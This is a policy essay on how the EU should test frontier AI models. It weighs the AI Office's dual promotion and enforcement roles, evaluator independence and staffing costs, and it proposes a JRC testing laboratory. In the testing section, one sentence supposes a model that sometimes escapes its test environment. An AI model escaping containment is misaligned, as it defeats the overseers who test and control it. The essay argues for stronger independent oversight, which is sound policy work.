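The AI Office's job is both to enforce the rules and to help European AI succeed. According to the OECD, the office coordinates the development of AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers.

The two jobs can overlap closely. On 15 July 2026, the Office held its workshop on evaluators' independence and published a report, drawing on more than 100 experts, on how the EU could become more competitive in frontier AI (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026).

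The Commission has also given computing power to a consortium to build an open-source European model. If that model passed the compute threshold for systemic risk, the AI Office would have to supervise a project the Commission had chosen and supported.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to a new body after years of complaints that promotion was getting in the way of safety.

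There is a case for keeping promotion and safety in the same body. Staff who help developers build models learn how models work, and the EU has few people with that knowledge. The AI Office also puts the two jobs in separate units. But officials would probably still be somewhat reluctant to recall the EU's best model.

The conflict could also make the Office too harsh. Most frontier developers are American, and one facing a large fine could accuse the Commission of protecting European rivals. Test results from a laboratory with no role in industrial policy would be harder to dismiss.

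None of this requires a new agency. The Commission could move the programmes that promote AI to another department under a different commissioner. Virkkunen is currently responsible for both Europe's technological sovereignty and the AI Office, so moving a few officials between departments that report to her would not achieve much.

### Testing and enforcing

Companies may hide problems from a tester who can punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred to have the UK institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power, according to Outsourcing Today's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. A company with a half-finished model that sometimes escapes its test environment has much more reason to show it to a tester who might help fix it than to one who might fine the company.

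*Looking ahead* (2025), a study of cooperation between the UK institute and the AI Office, notes that the institute handles companies' confidential information while the Office is a regulator. It accepts that the two will therefore sometimes have to work separately.

EU aviation law addresses this problem by keeping accident investigators independent of the regulators who enforce aviation rules, and by limiting who can use what pilots tell investigators. It does this because pilots who fear punishment say less, which makes future crashes more likely.

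Complete separation would not work for AI, though. If testers could never share their results with the AI Office, the Office would have to repeat their tests before the Commission could order a provider to reduce a systemic risk.

A laboratory could offer two kinds of test under different rules. In a voluntary test before release, it would share ordinary findings only with the company but tell the AI Office about any serious danger. In a formal evaluation, it would send all its findings to the Office. Different people should run the two tests on any one model, which is another reason for a reasonably large team.

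Some companies would still be reluctant to cooperate fully, because they couldn't be sure what the laboratory would consider a serious danger. This would matter less for the EU than for Britain, since the Commission can demand access to a model if a company doesn't cooperate.

### Who wants what?

Support for more outside testing grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, although its supporters do not agree on who should do it.

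On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the Commission. They called for mandatory testing before AI companies release frontier models, and for qualified outside experts to get enough access to assess the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and consider a new international body to verify compliance.

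The German chancellor and the prime ministers of Spain and the Netherlands signed the statement, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not. Without the United States and China, the statement will not bind the countries where most frontier developers work. France's absence also matters within the EU, because France has the most established testing institute of any member state. The signatories would still need people to carry out the required tests, and would have to decide who employs them.

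Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had called for international collaboration on testing frontier models six days earlier, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She was expected to invite Britain and Canada to take part. Collaboration could save the EU from building every test itself, but the EU would still need staff able to run its partners' tests and spot mistakes in them.

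The European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the Commission, issued a joint statement on 16 November. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* argues that Europe must expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies and the non-European actors that develop it. The summary's call for more expertise and testing infrastructure is good support for public testing, but it leaves open which institution should provide them, including whether it should be an agency or a laboratory.

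*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) focuses instead on guaranteed access to frontier AI, because the EU will depend on foreign companies if it cannot build such models itself. Nič reports the strategy's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost roughly €800 billion in the first three years. The strategy's supporters include Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

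The strategy would therefore let foreign AI companies build data centres in Europe in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to their best models. Its goal is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). Nič says another aim is to have more experts in public administration.

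Such contracts could greatly help a testing institute if they also gave public evaluators access before release. A company might then have to show the EU a model not yet on the European market, which the AI Act may not require. Hungary's proposal for EU safety teams inside the companies is meant to solve the same problem more directly.

### The case against a new body

The best argument against a new institute is that Europe does not have enough experienced testers to staff it. If the institute hired 50, many would probably come from the AI Office, national institutes and the evaluators that the Commission already pays, so the EU could end up with very little extra testing.

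Supporters can reply that stable public jobs would draw more engineers into the field, as research institutes have done in other sciences. That could plausibly happen over five years, but it wouldn't help much next year. A new body should therefore start small, borrow staff from national institutes, and train recent graduates alongside a few specialists.

Another objection is that the EU would repeat work that Britain already does well. Some repetition is useful, because two teams may find different problems. The EU also cannot count on receiving British results, since companies share information with the UK institute in confidence. The UK institute's access to models can depend on the US government, as the White House's request in September showed. An EU institute would face the same pressure, but it would at least be backed by the Commission's legal powers over models on the EU market.

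Access to models is a harder problem. Technology companies dispute whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on sale, and even an institute with 100 excellent engineers cannot test a model it does not receive. Legislators might do more good by settling when the Act applies than by founding an agency, but the EU would still need its own testers to make use of the access.

Cost is the weakest objection critics may raise. Employing 100 staff at €200,000 each would cost €20 million a year, and computing power might add €10 million. The total of €30 million is about ten times what the Commission spends each year on its tender for technical assistance, but less than a fifth of the European Food Safety Authority's budget. Providers could pay part of it through a fee, as Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees.

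Security could cost more than the salaries. A laboratory that held a company's model parameters would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. *AI preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends starting on a high-security data centre now because such facilities take years to build. Until one exists, the laboratory should test the most sensitive models on the company's machines.

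### A laboratory first, an agency later

A JRC laboratory seems the best first step. The Commission could set it up without waiting for a new law and start with about 50 people, including some on loan from France and Germany. They would concentrate on testing models for risks related to hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, leave tests of nuclear weapons knowledge to national authorities, and commission universities to study manipulation.

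The laboratory would need some protection from the rest of the Commission. Its head could have a fixed term, choose which voluntary tests to run, and publish methods and general findings without the AI Office's permission. The Commission could record its reasons whenever it rejected the laboratory's conclusion about a model, and share them with the Scientific Panel.

Legislators could review the arrangement after three years. If the Commission had repeatedly delayed tests or suppressed awkward findings, that would be a strong reason to turn the laboratory into an independent agency. The agency could take over the laboratory's staff, software and secure site, so it would not have to spend its first few years hiring.
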